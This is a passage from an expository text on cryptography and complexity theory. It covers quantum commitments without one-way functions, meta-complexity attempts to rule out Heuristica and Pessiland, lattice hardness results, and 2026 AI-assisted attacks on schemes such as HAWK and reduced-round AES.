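Mayers's proof does not cover the relativistic commitments of the previous section, although he claimed that it also covered protocols based on relativity. The proof assumes that Alice can act on everything she holds at once, but the ministry's two agents are too far apart to do so in time. *A short impossibility proof of Quantum Bit Commitment* (2009) describes doubts that the early proofs covered every conceivable protocol, and gives another proof.

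The theorem shows that an operation exists that would let Alice cheat, but she may be unable to find or perform it in a reasonable time. A quantum commitment, like a classical one, can therefore be secure if one of its two guarantees only has to hold against efficient attackers. For more than twenty years, researchers took this to mean that quantum commitments need the same hard problems as classical ones.

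### States that only look random

A state of n qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits, can combine all 2^n strings of n bits, each with its own weight, which may be negative. With two qubits, for example, the strings 00, 01 and 11 could each have weight 1/2 and 10 could have weight −1/2. The chance of measuring a particular string is the square of its weight, here 1/4 for each, so a direct measurement does not reveal which string has the minus sign.

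*Pseudorandom States, Non-Cloning Theorems and Quantum Money* (Ji, Liu and Song, 2017) used such signs to define a quantum analogue of the pseudorandom generator. A family of pseudorandom states has one state per key. Anyone who knows the key can prepare the state efficiently, but no efficient quantum algorithm can tell copies of it from copies of a completely random state. The construction needs a one-way function that is secure against quantum computers. One version gives all strings equal weight and sets the signs with a pseudorandom function.

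An NP solver breaks that version. The attacker measures enough copies to learn some relations between the signs, then uses the solver to find a key that fits them. But this attack depends on how the states are made. In general, an attacker holds a quantum state, while an NP solver takes only bit strings as input. Measuring the state yields a string but destroys most of the state's information.

In *Quantum Pseudorandomness and Classical Complexity* (2021), William Kretschmer described an oracle with which quantum computers can solve every problem whose certificates, even quantum ones, a quantum computer can check, but pseudorandom states still exist. These states do need some problem to be hard. He also proved that they cannot exist if quantum computers can efficiently solve the problems in a class called PP, which amounts to being able to count certificates exactly.

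### Commitments from two kinds of state

In the same year Tomoyuki Morimae and Takashi Yamakawa, in *Quantum commitments and signatures without one-way functions* (2021), asked whether commitments need one-way functions at all. Pseudorandom states turned out to be enough. With a key of 128 bits and states of 384 qubits, a commitment can work as follows:

1. To commit to 0, Alice prepares a combination of all 2^128 keys, each joined to its pseudorandom state. She keeps the part that holds the key and sends the rest.
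2. To commit to 1, she prepares 384 entangled pairs of qubits and sends one half of each.
3. To open the commitment, she sends what she kept. Bob runs the preparation for the announced bit backwards and checks that he gets the blank state with which it starts.

Until then, Bob has either a pseudorandom state with an unknown key or 384 completely random qubits, and he cannot efficiently tell which. The commitment is binding even if Alice has unlimited computing power. The pseudorandom states span at most 2^128 of the 2^384 dimensions available to 384 qubits, so the fidelity F between the two states Bob might hold is at most 2^(−128). In this scheme, Alice's best chance of opening an honest commitment to 0 as 1 is F², which is at most 2^(−256).

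She could also start with a superposition of the commitments to 0 and 1, leaving the value undecided until the end. But her chances of opening it as 0 and of opening it as 1 add up to at most 1 + 2^(−128), so she gains practically nothing over choosing the value by coin toss beforehand.

The quantum commitment scheme requires only an EFI pair, which is two kinds of quantum state that are efficient to prepare and statistically far apart but computationally indistinguishable. Pseudorandom states also give a weak form of signature that works for only one message and has a quantum public key. Nobody can copy that key, so an arbitrator who joins a dispute late may find that the owner has already given away every copy.

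### From commitments to oblivious transfer

With classical messages, oblivious transfer seems to require Cryptomania. If the parties can send photons, commitments are enough. Suppose Bob wants one of Alice's two messages:

1. Alice sends 1,000 random bits as photons in random bases.
2. Bob measures each photon in a random basis and commits to the basis and the result.
3. Alice picks 500 photons at random. Bob opens those commitments, and she checks his results wherever he used her basis.
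4. Alice announces her bases for the other 500. Bob used the same basis for about 250 of them, so he knows those bits and has only random results for the rest.
5. Bob sends Alice two lists of positions, one with bits he knows and one with bits he does not. He puts the list he knows first if he wants the first message, and second otherwise.
6. Alice encrypts each message with a hash of her bits at the positions on the matching list.

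Bob can decrypt only one message. Alice doesn't know which, because he has not revealed his bases for these photons.

Bob could read both messages if he stored the photons until Alice announced her bases. The commitments prevent this. If he left 200 of the 1,000 photons unmeasured, about 100 of them would be in Alice's sample. He would have to invent results for those, and each would expose him with probability 1/4, so he would go undetected about 3 times in 10^13. Unlike relativistic commitments, those from an EFI pair are suitable here, because a receiver with unlimited time could measure the committed value, which means it is effectively fixed.

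In a Minicrypt with quantum links, the two governments could therefore compare their positions on the demilitarised zone without a helper. This world is still distinct from Cryptomania, because it may lack public-key encryption with an ordinary key that anyone can copy. Barhoush and Behera (2026), in *Quantum Cryptomania with Classical Communication without One-Way Functions*, report that one-way functions are enough for encryption with quantum public keys, but the owner has to supply each sender with a copy of the key. They also cite a proof that, if decryption must never fail, no black-box construction yields ordinary public keys from one-way functions, even for users with quantum computers.

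### Two oracle worlds with P = NP

Kretschmer's 2021 oracle was a quantum operation, which ordinary computers cannot query. Some statements hold for every classical oracle but fail for certain quantum ones, so his result might have depended on the oracle being quantum. *Quantum Cryptography in Algorithmica* removes this doubt by constructing a classical oracle for which P = NP and pseudorandom states exist, though it proves the states secure only against attackers who receive a single copy. Single-copy security is enough for the commitments above, and therefore for oblivious transfer, secure computation and zero-knowledge proofs.

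One part of the oracle is a random function, and the other answers every NP question about either part, which makes P = NP. To prepare the state for key k, a user starts with an equal superposition of all strings, flips signs according to a random function f_k, applies a quantum Fourier transform, and flips signs again according to a second function g_k.

The security proof uses a problem called Forrelation. Two functions are forrelated if one noticeably resembles the Fourier transform of the other. A quantum computer can detect this quickly, but an ordinary computer cannot, even with an NP solver. Earlier work had shown that even a quantum computer with an NP solver cannot quickly find one forrelated pair in an exponentially long list of random pairs. An attacker who could recognise the pseudorandom states could find such a pair.

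Kretschmer, Qian and Tal (2024), in *Quantum-Computable One-Way Functions without One-Way Functions*, went further and eliminated the quantum messages. Their oracle hides each output bit of a function behind a pair of random functions, which are unrelated for a 0 and forrelated for a 1. A quantum computer can read the bits, while an ordinary computer sees only noise. In this way the oracle conceals three functions:

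- G turns a secret trapdoor into a public key.
- F turns a public key and an input x into an output y.
- I recovers x from y for anyone who has the trapdoor.

In this world P = NP, yet F is a trapdoor one-way function that quantum computers can evaluate but cannot invert without the trapdoor. Public-key encryption, oblivious transfer and signatures of the usual strength therefore exist with classical keys and messages. Users need a quantum computer, but no quantum network or quantum storage. Kretschmer and his co-authors conclude that this world is Algorithmica for classical computers and Cryptomania for quantum computers.

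In Algorithmica, a forger can recover a signing key by inverting key generation. That attack fails in this world because an NP solver works only with certificates that an ordinary computer can check, and checking whether a candidate secret key matches the public key takes a quantum computer.

Both papers show only that techniques which carry over to oracles cannot prove that P = NP would rule out quantum commitments or signatures. Neither proves that these tools exist. The first result is easier to put to use. Its functions f_k and g_k could come from an existing hash function such as SHA-3, so anyone with a good enough quantum computer could try the commitments. The second requires a problem outside the oracle setting that quantum computers can solve but ordinary computers could not, even if P = NP, and researchers have no candidate. Factoring does not qualify, because an NP solver can do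 it too.

### Worlds below Minicrypt

Cryptographers call the territory in which quantum tools exist without one-way functions Microcrypt. Carrasco, Eisert and colleagues (2026), in *Instantiating Microcrypt*, describe three regions:

| Region | Its tools fail if quantum computers can efficiently | Simplest known tool |
|---|---|---|
| Quantumania | find every ordinary certificate that a quantum computer can check | A puzzle that a quantum computer produces together with its answer, and whose answers it can check |
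| Countcrypt | count certificates exactly | The same kind of puzzle, but checking an answer may take unlimited time |
| Nanocrypt | do something still more powerful, if anything | An EFI pair |

The puzzle in Quantumania is the kind of problem Professor Grouse wanted to give his class. In Pessiland, Gauss solves Grouse's problem by recovering the random bits used to generate it. With a quantum computer, Grouse can get his randomness from a measurement, which leaves no input bits to recover. Barhoush and Behera used this difference in October 2026 to describe a world that has public-key encryption with ordinary keys and messages but no one-way functions, even for quantum computers. Their oracle is quantum, so their result has the same caveat as Kretschmer's first.

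In the November preprint *Classical Oracle Separation of QMA from the QCMA Hierarchy and Quantum Cryptography*, Cakan (2026) uses a classical oracle that lets ordinary computers find every ordinary certificate a quantum computer can check. Quantumania's tools all fail there, and quantum computers find these certificates no faster than ordinary computers do. Public-key encryption survives if the decryption key is a quantum state. Signatures survive if the signing key is a quantum state, but either the signatures or the keys for checking them must be quantum states too, so the ministry could not photocopy everything an arbitrator needs.

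According to Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Discover a New Foundation for Quantum Secrecy*, Alex Lombardi, Fermi Ma and John Wright showed that a certain quantum commitment is secure even against an attacker who can make one query to an oracle that solves every problem with an ordinary string as input, including problems that no computer can solve. It is not known whether several queries would help the attacker.

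### The search for a concrete assumption

To use these tools in Algorithmica, people would need a specific family of states that stays secure when P = NP. One of the few candidates was the family of Hamiltonian phase states, in which all strings are equally likely and the key determines their phases, which generalise the plus and minus signs. In September 2026, two groups showed that if these states hide their keys, ordinary one-way functions exist. Algorithmica has no one-way functions, so the states are useless there. Dominik Hangleiter, who had helped propose the states, co-wrote *Instantiating Microcrypt*, which contains one of the two proofs.

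The other proof, in *How Not to Build Microcrypt* (Gulati, Khurana and Tomer, 2026), applies to any family in which an ordinary computer can calculate the weight and phase of a given string from the key. The attacker measures copies of the state and records the results. An ordinary computer can calculate how likely each candidate key's state was to produce those results, so an NP solver can find the key whose state was most likely to produce them.

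A direct measurement reveals only how likely each string is, so the attacker needs two rounds. In the first, the solver finds a key with roughly the right probabilities, and the attacker uses it to prepare a reference state with those probabilities but no phase differences. In the second, he makes the reference state interfere with further copies of the unknown state to learn how the phases of pairs of strings differ, and the solver searches again with this information.

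If an ordinary computer can also efficiently produce such records from a key and some random bits, then inverting that computation would reveal a suitable key, so states that hide their keys yield a one-way function. This argument applies to many published constructions. Gulati and colleagues list eight architectures that their methods do not break, most of which mix the state in several rounds, but they caution that a better attack might. Their methods also do not directly break the states from *Quantum Cryptography in Algorithmica*, because each weight in those states is a sum over all 2^n strings.

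Another approach starts from the quantum computers that companies have built to outperform ordinary ones. Dakshita Khurana and Kabir Tomer showed in *Founding Quantum Cryptography on Quantum Advantage, or, Towards Cryptography from #P-Hardness* (2024) that one-way puzzles, which are enough to build quantum commitments, exist if estimating the output probabilities of random quantum circuits is as hard as counting certificates exactly and some mild further assumptions hold.

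This kind of hardness could survive in Algorithmica. Stockmeyer's method estimates the number of certificates there, but the probability of a quantum output is the square of a sum in which positive and negative terms nearly cancel. If the positive terms add up to 1,000,000 and the negative ones to 999,990, even estimates accurate to 1 per cent are almost useless for finding the difference.

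## Attempts to rule out some of the worlds

P ≠ NP holds in Heuristica and Pessiland, yet signatures and commitments fail in both. A proof of P ≠ NP would therefore guarantee these tools only together with proofs of two further implications:

- If P ≠ NP, then some NP problem is hard on average. This would exclude Heuristica.
- If some NP problem is hard on average, then one-way functions exist. This would exclude Pessiland.

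Ruling out Heuristica requires proving that if P ≠ NP, then some NP problems are hard on average. Ruling out Pessiland requires proving that if some NP problems are hard on average, then one-way functions exist. Proving only one of these implications would leave the other world possible. Proving both would show that P ≠ NP implies the existence of one-way functions, and therefore of digital signatures and commitments.

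The practical value of such a proof would depend on the key size it requires. Suppose it showed how to turn any method of forging signatures with n^5-bit keys into a method of solving logical formulas with n variables. To benefit from the hardness of formulas with 1,000 variables, a ministry would need a key of 10^15 bits, or 125 terabytes.

### Counting a prover's lies

The natural way to rule out Heuristica is a reduction from satisfiability (SAT), the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a given logical formula true. The reduction would solve SAT for every formula by querying a solver that is reliable only on typical instances of some NP problem. It is non-adaptive if it fixes all its queries before receiving any answers, and black-box if it works with any such solver and uses only the solver's answers, not its code.

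In 1993 Joan Feigenbaum and Lance Fortnow showed that a non-adaptive reduction almost certainly does not exist if each of its questions, taken alone, has the same distribution as a typical instance. Their argument turns the reduction into a method of proving that a formula has no satisfying choice. A prover with unlimited computing power takes the solver's place:

1. The checker runs the reduction a million times with fresh random choices and sends all the questions to the prover. Suppose each run asks ten questions.
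2. The prover answers them and supplies a certificate for every yes, so he can lie only by answering no when the truth is yes.
3. The checker counts the certificates. If 40 per cent of typical instances have the answer yes, the million questions in each of the ten positions include about 400,000 such instances, give or take 500. He insists on at least 398,000 certificates per position.

The true number is almost certainly below 402,000, so the prover can lie about at most 4,000 questions in each position. His lies affect at most 40,000 runs, or 4 per cent, and most runs still end in the right verdict.

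The checker has to know the figure of 40 per cent, which is a single number for each input length. Given that number, every unsatisfiable formula would have a short proof that an efficient algorithm can check. The polynomial hierarchy, which contains all problems with a fixed number of nested layers of NP questions, such as finding the smallest circuit, would then collapse, meaning that layers beyond the third would add no new problems. Most researchers do not believe that the hierarchy collapses.

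Bogdanov and Trevisan extended the result to black-box, non-adaptive reductions whose queries can have any distribution. If such a reduction makes one query far more often than that query appears among typical instances, a solver can answer it wrongly and still count as reliable, so the reduction must tolerate a wrong answer there. For all other queries, the checker can limit false answers with a more elaborate count. Adi Akavia and others proved a similar result for reductions that use an inverter instead of an average-case solver.

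Adaptive reductions escape the argument, because a single lie can change every later question. So do reductions that use the solver's code. Dan Gutfreund, Ronen Shaltiel and Amnon Ta-Shma showed in 2005 how much the code can reveal. Suppose P ≠ NP and somebody offers a fast program A that supposedly finds a satisfying choice for every satisfiable formula. A must fail on some of them. Whether a satisfiable formula of length n defeats A is an NP question, so it can take the form of another formula, Φ, on which one can run A:

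- If A solves Φ, its answer contains a formula that defeats A.
- If A does not solve Φ, then Φ itself defeats A.

Researchers call such a procedure a "dreambreaker" (Pich and Santhanam, 2023, *Towards P ≠ NP from Extended Frege lower bounds*). A dreambreaker does not exclude Heuristica, because Φ describes A's whole computation and takes longer to write down than A takes to run. Slower programs therefore need slower dreambreakers, whereas excluding Heuristica requires one efficient source of instances that defeats all efficient programs.

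### The shortest program that prints a string

Since 2018, researchers have avoided the barrier by using problems about how compressible a string is. The time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K^t(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps.

A string that repeats 01 half a million times has a million bits, but a program of about 30 characters, or 240 bits, can print it. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. Fewer than 2^(n−10) programs are shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one in 1,000 n-bit strings have a program that short.

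The time limit can make a large difference. Take a million chess positions, listed in some simple order, and write 1 for each in which White can force a win and 0 for the others. A short program could print this string by searching through all possible games, but it would take far too long. The shortest program that finishes within a realistic limit t may have to store most of the answers.

*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* describes the corresponding decision problem, MINKT, which is to decide, given x, t and s, whether some program of at most s bits prints x within t steps. MINKT is in NP if t is at most polynomial in the input length, because anyone can check a proposed program by running it. The study of such problems is called meta-complexity because the problems are themselves about the complexity of their inputs.

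### From typical strings to all strings

Hirahara's theorem that a learner in Heuristica can estimate K^t for every string dates from 2018. It derives a worst-case algorithm from an average-case assumption, which is the kind of step that the barrier seemed to forbid. A simplified version of the argument shows how he avoided it. Suppose x has 1,000 bits, and the question is whether a 200-bit program prints it quickly:

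1. The algorithm draws 300 random strings of 1,000 bits. For each of them, it records whether x has an odd number of ones at the positions where the random string has a 1.
2. It joins the 300,000 random bits and the 300 recorded bits into one long string.
3. It asks the average-case solver whether the long string is compressible, and repeats all the steps several times.

If x has a 200-bit program, the long string has a description of about 300,200 bits, because x and the random strings determine the recorded bits. A solver that never errs then never labels the long string incompressible, although it labels nearly all truly random strings of the same length incompressible.

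If the solver treats the long string differently from a random one, it helps to guess one recorded bit from the earlier ones, by the same argument of Yao's that turned a test for rules into a predictor. Goldreich and Levin's method recovers x from such guesses. A program that contains the solver's code, at most 300 recorded bits and a short note on which candidate to choose can therefore print x. The program also needs random strings, but a newer version of the measure doesn't count them toward its length. So if x has no program of slightly more than 300 bits, the solver must treat the long string like a random one, and its answers reveal the difference. Recording fewer bits narrows the margin.

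The program that prints x is short and fast only because the solver is an efficient algorithm with short code. The argument fails if an arbitrary black box replaces the solver, so the barrier does not apply.

So if estimating K^t within this margin is hard in the worst case, some NP problem is hard on average. If the estimation problem were NP-hard, which nobody has proved, this would exclude the stricter version of Heuristica, in which solvers never err.

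### An exponential detour

In 2021 Hirahara proved that if all problems in the polynomial hierarchy are easy on average, then an algorithm can solve each of them on every input in time 2^O(n/log n), where n is the input length. So if some problem in the hierarchy takes longer than that in the worst case, some problem in the hierarchy is hard on average. For NP problems in which no instance has more than one certificate, he proved the same time bound assuming only that NP is easy on average.

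In *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity*, Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026) give a version of the argument that relies on a rule about description lengths. If the hierarchy is easy on average, describing an instance x together with a certificate y takes about as many bits as describing x and then describing y to someone who has x. Let y be the alphabetically first certificate. Since x determines y, the pair needs hardly more bits than x alone, so y has a short description given x. The length of that description is at most about the number of bits by which the description of x shrinks when the time limit rises from t to some polynomial in t. The algorithm finds y by trying all programs of that length.

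For most instances, the description shrinks by only a few bits. It can shrink by much more for the worst ones, but not at every time limit, because a description of about n bits cannot shrink by more than about n bits in total. Repeatedly squaring the time limit takes on the order of log n steps to exceed 2^(n/log n), so in at least one step the description shrinks by no more than about n/log n bits.

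The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not affect this theorem. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) describes algorithms that test whether formulas with n variables and short clauses are satisfiable in time 2^O(n · log log n/√(log n)). In Hirahara's theorem, however, n is the number of bits in the input. Naming one of v variables takes about log v bits, so a formula of n bits has at most about n/log n variables. Even trying every assignment therefore takes only about 2^(n/log n) attempts. The theorem needs a problem with longer certificates, such as finding an n-bit input that an efficient function maps to a given n-bit output. If the function takes n² steps, translating this problem into a formula creates so many variables that the new algorithms are slower than trying every input.

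Brunner and colleagues propose replacing the refuted hypothesis with one from 1990, under which no algorithm solves SAT on formulas of length L in time 2^(L^(1−ε)) for any constant ε above 0. This hypothesis is too weak for Hirahara's theorem because it still allows an algorithm that takes 2^(n/log n) steps, which is slower than all the algorithms it rules out.

### What is missing for Heuristica

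Goldberg and colleagues also show exactly what an efficient version of Hirahara's result would require. They consider a form of Heuristica in which the whole hierarchy is easy on average but not in the worst case. Ruling out ordinary Heuristica would also rule out this form, so this form is easier to rule out.

The standard and mild-gap estimation problems both require an algorithm to distinguish strings that have an s-bit program running within t steps from strings that have no such program even with slightly more bits and a larger step limit. The larger limit is a polynomial in t in the standard problem, but only t plus a polynomial in n in the mild-gap problem. For n = 1,000 and t = 10^12, it might be 10^24 steps in the standard problem and 10^12 + 10^9 in the mild-gap problem. The programs may also query an oracle for problems in the hierarchy.

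The hierarchy is easy on average exactly when the standard problem is easy for every string, and it is easy in the worst case exactly when the mild-gap problem is. One reason is that an algorithm for the mild-gap problem would imply that certificates have short descriptions. If an instance has only one certificate, a program of length O(log n) could print it from the instance. There are only polynomially many such programs, so running randomly chosen ones would soon produce the certificate.

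Ruling out this form of Heuristica is therefore equivalent to proving that an efficient algorithm for the standard problem yields one for the mild-gap problem. Goldberg and colleagues proved a similar implication for typical strings, where they could remove the difference in time limits. For all strings, they constructed an oracle with which the standard problem is easy and the mild-gap problem is hard, so techniques that still work in the presence of any oracle cannot prove the implication for all strings.

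### A single problem that decides about Pessiland

In 2020 Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass proved that one-way functions exist if and only if computing K^t is mildly hard on average for a suitable polynomial time limit, such as t = 2n. Mildly hard means that for some polynomial p, every efficient algorithm gets K^t(x) wrong for at least a fraction 1/p(n) of all n-bit strings x. The difficulty is in computing the exact value. An estimate is trivial because K^t(x) is close to n for nearly all n-bit strings.

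If K^t is hard to compute, the following function f is one-way. It takes a number ℓ and a program of ℓ bits, runs the program for t steps, and outputs ℓ together with whatever the program printed. Given ℓ and x, an inverter for f finds an ℓ-bit program that prints x within t steps, if there is one. Trying ℓ = 1, 2, 3 and so on until the inverter succeeds therefore gives K^t(x).

The inverter is reliable only on typical outputs of f, but that is enough for it to work on most random strings. Every 1,000-bit string has a program of about 1,010 bits that simply contains the string, so f produces it at least about a millionth as often as a uniformly random choice would. If the inverter fails on one in a billion outputs of f, it fails on at most about one in 1,000 random strings.

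In the other direction, a one-way function yields a pseudorandom generator, whose outputs have shorter programs than random strings. An algorithm for K^t would therefore recognise the outputs, unless its few errors all fell on them. Liu and Pass prevent this with a generator that stretches its seed only slightly. Suppose it turns 980 bits into 1,000 and never repeats an output. Then about one 1,000-bit string in a million is an output, so an algorithm that errs on one string in ten million must be correct on at least roughly nine outputs in ten.

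Impagliazzo and Levin constructed an artificial problem that is hard on average if any NP problem is. Ruling out Pessiland therefore means proving that if this problem is hard on average, then K^t is mildly hard.

The type of error matters. Levin proposed a variant of the measure that adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length. Liu and Pass showed in 2021 that one-way functions exist, at least for infinitely many input lengths, if and only if this variant is mildly hard for algorithms that may err without warning. For algorithms that must print a question mark instead of erring, the same hardness is equivalent to EXP ≠ BPP. Hardly any researchers doubt this statement, which means that some problem solvable in exponential time has no efficient randomised algorithm.

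### Both worlds at once

In 2023, Hirahara gave a condition under which worst-case hardness of NP implies one-way functions. The condition involves the length of the shortest program that prints x when given a random output of a specified efficient process. If one-way functions don't exist, an efficient algorithm can approximate this length for every x and every process. So if approximating it is NP-hard and NP is hard in the worst case, one-way functions exist.

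He also proved the converse, that one-way functions make the approximation NP-hard. If NP is easy, every problem is trivially NP-hard, because the reduction can solve the instance itself. So, apart from questions about input lengths, proving this approximation problem NP-hard is equivalent to excluding both Heuristica and Pessiland. Worst-case hardness would also imply one-way functions if obfuscation exists, but that is an additional assumption.

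A simple enough proof that breaking one-way functions leads to an efficient solver for SAT might even help to settle P ≠ NP. Pich and Santhanam consider a weak theory of arithmetic that formalises efficient reasoning. Suppose this theory can prove that implication, along with a further statement about hard functions. Then P ≠ NP would follow if some logical truths have no short proofs in a single well-studied proof system.

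### Worst-case hardness from lattices

For some lattice problems, researchers can already derive average-case hardness from worst-case hardness. A lattice consists of all integer combinations of some given vectors. The vectors (5, 2) and (7, 3), for example, generate a lattice that contains the much shorter vector (1, 0), because 3 · (5, 2) − 2 · (7, 3) = (1, 0). Finding short vectors is easy in two dimensions but much harder in hundreds. An algorithm approximates the shortest nonzero vector within a factor γ if it finds one at most γ times as long. In the closest vector problem, the task is to find the lattice point nearest to a given target point.

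In 1996 Miklós Ajtai described a function that adds up some of m public lists of n random numbers, calculating modulo q. The input determines which lists to add. He proved that anyone who can invert this function for random lists can approximate the shortest vector in every n-dimensional lattice within a fixed power of n:

1. The reduction picks random points of the given lattice and adds noise to each. It converts the positions of the noisy points into lists of numbers modulo q. If the noise is wide enough to blur the lattice completely, these lists look uniformly random, whatever the lattice is.
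2. It adds up a random selection of the lists and runs the inverter on the sum, which usually returns a different selection with the same sum.
3. The difference between the two selections is a combination of lists that cancels modulo q. The same combination of the noise vectors is a vector of the lattice.

This vector is short because the noise is small, but the noise has to be wider than the gaps in the lattice, so the vector may be much longer than the shortest one. Daniele Micciancio and Oded Regev later reduced the factor to about n.

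Regev's public-key encryption from 2005 relies on the difficulty of solving linear equations modulo q with a small error in each. He showed that an algorithm for solving random equations of this kind can be turned into a quantum algorithm that approximates lattice problems within a factor of about n^1.5. Chris Peikert gave a reduction for ordinary computers in 2009, with a factor of about n². If these problems are hard to approximate within these factors on some lattices, we live in Cryptomania.

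P ≠ NP is not known to imply that lattice problems are hard at the approximation factors used in cryptography, so an efficient attack on lattice-based encryption would not show that we live in Algorithmica, where P = NP. Dorit Aharonov and Oded Regev showed that when the factor is a suitable constant times √n, there are short certificates both for a target being close to the lattice and for it being far away. If the problem were NP-hard at this factor, every unsatisfiable formula would have a short proof of unsatisfiability, and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its first level.

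### The closest vector results of August 2026

For more than twenty years, the best NP-hardness result for the closest vector problem came from Dinur, Kindler and colleagues' *Approximating CVP to within almost-polynomial factors is NP-hard* (2003). Their approximation factor, n^(c/log log n) for some constant c, grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced hardness for a fixed power, proved by an internal version of the company's model Astra. MathWorld gives the factor as n^(1/400), which exceeds 2 only in lattices with more than 2^400 dimensions.

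Within days, Song (2026), in *Hardness of Euclidean Closest Vector within n^(1/2−ε) and Binary Nearest Codeword*, raised the factor to n^(1/2−ε) for every constant ε above 0. The table compares these results with the factors that cryptography needs:

| Factor | For n = 1,000 | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| n^(1/400) | 1.02 | Closest vector is NP-hard (OpenAI) |
| n^0.45 | 22 | Closest vector is NP-hard (Song) |
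| √n, up to a constant | 32 | Yes and no answers both have short certificates |
| About n | 1,000 | Ajtai's function is one-way if the worst case is hard |
| About n^1.5 | 32,000 | Regev's encryption is secure if the worst case is hard for quantum computers |
| About n² | 1,000,000 | Regev's encryption is secure if the worst case is hard for ordinary computers |

OpenAI says that people prepared the manuscript with the model's help and that the model then wrote a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The check does not show that the Lean proof matches the published text. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen found that the two did not match for OpenAI's later proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, although Hansen believes that the Lean version solves the problem.

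The closest vector claim no longer depends on OpenAI's proof alone, because Song's stronger theorem implies it. Song's paper is still a preprint. Gao (2026), *Mathematics and Efficiency of Song's CVP Hardness Reduction*, also a preprint, explains Song's proof to graduate students and gives a more compact version, written with the help of GPT-6 Astra.

As Gao explains, the construction starts with a logical formula, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The clause "a or b or c" holds exactly when (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c) = 0. A helper variable u = (1 − a)(1 − b) turns this into two equations with products of at most two variables. Treating each product as a separate unknown makes the equations linear. A large system built from them has a solution with few nonzero entries if the formula is satisfiable, and otherwise every solution has many more. The ratio between these two counts of nonzero entries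 determines the approximation factor.

The resulting lattices are enormous. To reach a factor of N^0.45, where N is the lattice's dimension, Gao's version turns a formula whose variables and clauses total n into a lattice of about n^485 dimensions, ignoring logarithmic factors. For n = 100, that is more than 10^900 dimensions. The theorem therefore provides no evidence that lattice problems of practical size are hard.

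NP-hardness results are weaker for the shortest vector problem, which is closer to the problem in Ajtai's reduction. The title of an August preprint, *Euclidean SVP is deterministically NP-hard to approximate within any constant factor* (2026), states its result. Earlier proofs reached larger factors but needed assumptions somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP. Practical schemes mostly use lattices with additional algebraic structure. *NP-hardness of ideal lattice problems* (2026) covers some structured lattices, with a factor of √2 for the shortest vector and n^(1/2−ε) for the closest, but these lattices come from a different kind of number system than those in the standard encryption schemes.

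If Song's proof is correct, the closest vector problem is NP-hard to approximate within factors up to almost √n, and this range can hardly be extended. Basing cryptography on an NP-hard lattice problem would therefore require a reduction like Ajtai's that loses a factor smaller than √n. Bogdanov and Trevisan point out that such a reduction from an NP-complete lattice problem would settle whether average-case hardness follows from worst-case hardness. If it also produced a one-way function, as Ajtai's does, it would rule out both Heuristica and Pessiland. But the barrier applies here too, so the reduction would have to be adaptive or use the attacker's code.

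## What recent attacks by AI systems say about which world is ours

Nobody has proved any of the five worlds impossible, so the evidence about which one is ours consists mainly of attacks that people have tried. In 2026 researchers began to find new attacks with AI systems. An attack may only weaken a single scheme, or it may break a family of assumptions or even exclude a world.

SIKE, a key agreement scheme, was broken in 2022 by an attack that took about an hour on an ordinary PC. The attack used extra data that SIKE's users publish, so it did not break some other schemes from the same branch of mathematics. Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm would break many more schemes, including RSA and Diffie–Hellman, because it could factor numbers and find exponents efficiently on a large enough quantum computer. But it did not break encryption based on lattices and error-correcting codes, so even Shor's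 algorithm did not rule out Cryptomania for people with quantum computers.

Excluding Cryptomania would require an efficient attack on every key agreement protocol, including those nobody has invented yet. Excluding Minicrypt as well would require an inverter for every efficient function, though one for Levin's universal function would be enough. An efficient solver for one NP-complete problem would leave only Algorithmica. Attacks can therefore only move us towards Algorithmica. A failed attack makes hardness more plausible but doesn't prove it.

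### HAWK, McEliece and seven rounds of AES

HAWK is a signature scheme that had reached the third round of a competition run by the American standards institute NIST. Its security depends on how hard it is to find the rotation that turns one lattice into another. Earlier work had shown that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would help an attacker, but not whether anyone could find such a symmetry in HAWK's lattice. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had found one.

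This lowered the number of steps needed to recover a HAWK-256 key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) gives the running time as three hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores. Finding and checking the attack took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The researcher who supervised the work was not an expert on lattices.

HAWK-256 is a small version that the designers published as a challenge, not for use. The attack remains impractical against larger versions. Its running time is still exponential, so doubling the key length would restore the original security. But HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency, and its designers withdrew it from the competition within days of the announcement.

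The attack does not rule out any of the five worlds. Even a complete break of HAWK would show only that one candidate for a one-way function is not one, and signatures can be built from any other one-way function. The attack does weaken the common argument that other schemes are secure because experts have looked for attacks and found none. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. According to Matthew Green's blog Cryptography Engineering, the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics, only a more thorough use of known tools.

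McEliece's encryption scheme from 1978 had a much longer record. AI Frontiers reports that in August 2026 researchers published an attack that, by preliminary estimates, finds the secret key with less computation than NIST's security levels require. The researchers acknowledged AI's help with their proof. The owner of a McEliece key starts with an error-correcting code that she can decode efficiently, and publishes a disguised version of it. An efficient way to undo the disguise would reveal the key, but it would not show that random codes, which have no disguise, are easy to decode. Cryptographers can build public-key encryption from random codes too.

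Anthropic's other July result is an attack on AES, the standard cipher for encryption with a shared key. With a 128-bit key, AES scrambles each block of data in ten rounds, but the attack works only on a seven-round version. The best earlier attack had to try 256 values at one stage. Mythos Preview found a way to avoid this guessing. The change requires more computation elsewhere but makes the attack 200 to 800 times faster overall.

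The attacker still needs 2^105 blocks of his choice encrypted under the secret key. At a billion encryptions per second, collecting them would take about 1.3 million billion years. Nobody can test the attack by running it, and two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to convince themselves that it was correct. The HAWK attack was much easier to check, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers a key.

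### A faster attack on structured lattices

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices that include results from an unreleased Claude model. One describes a quantum algorithm for some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, NIST's lattice-based standards for key agreement and signatures. The algorithm exploits a kind of repetition that these standards use to save space.

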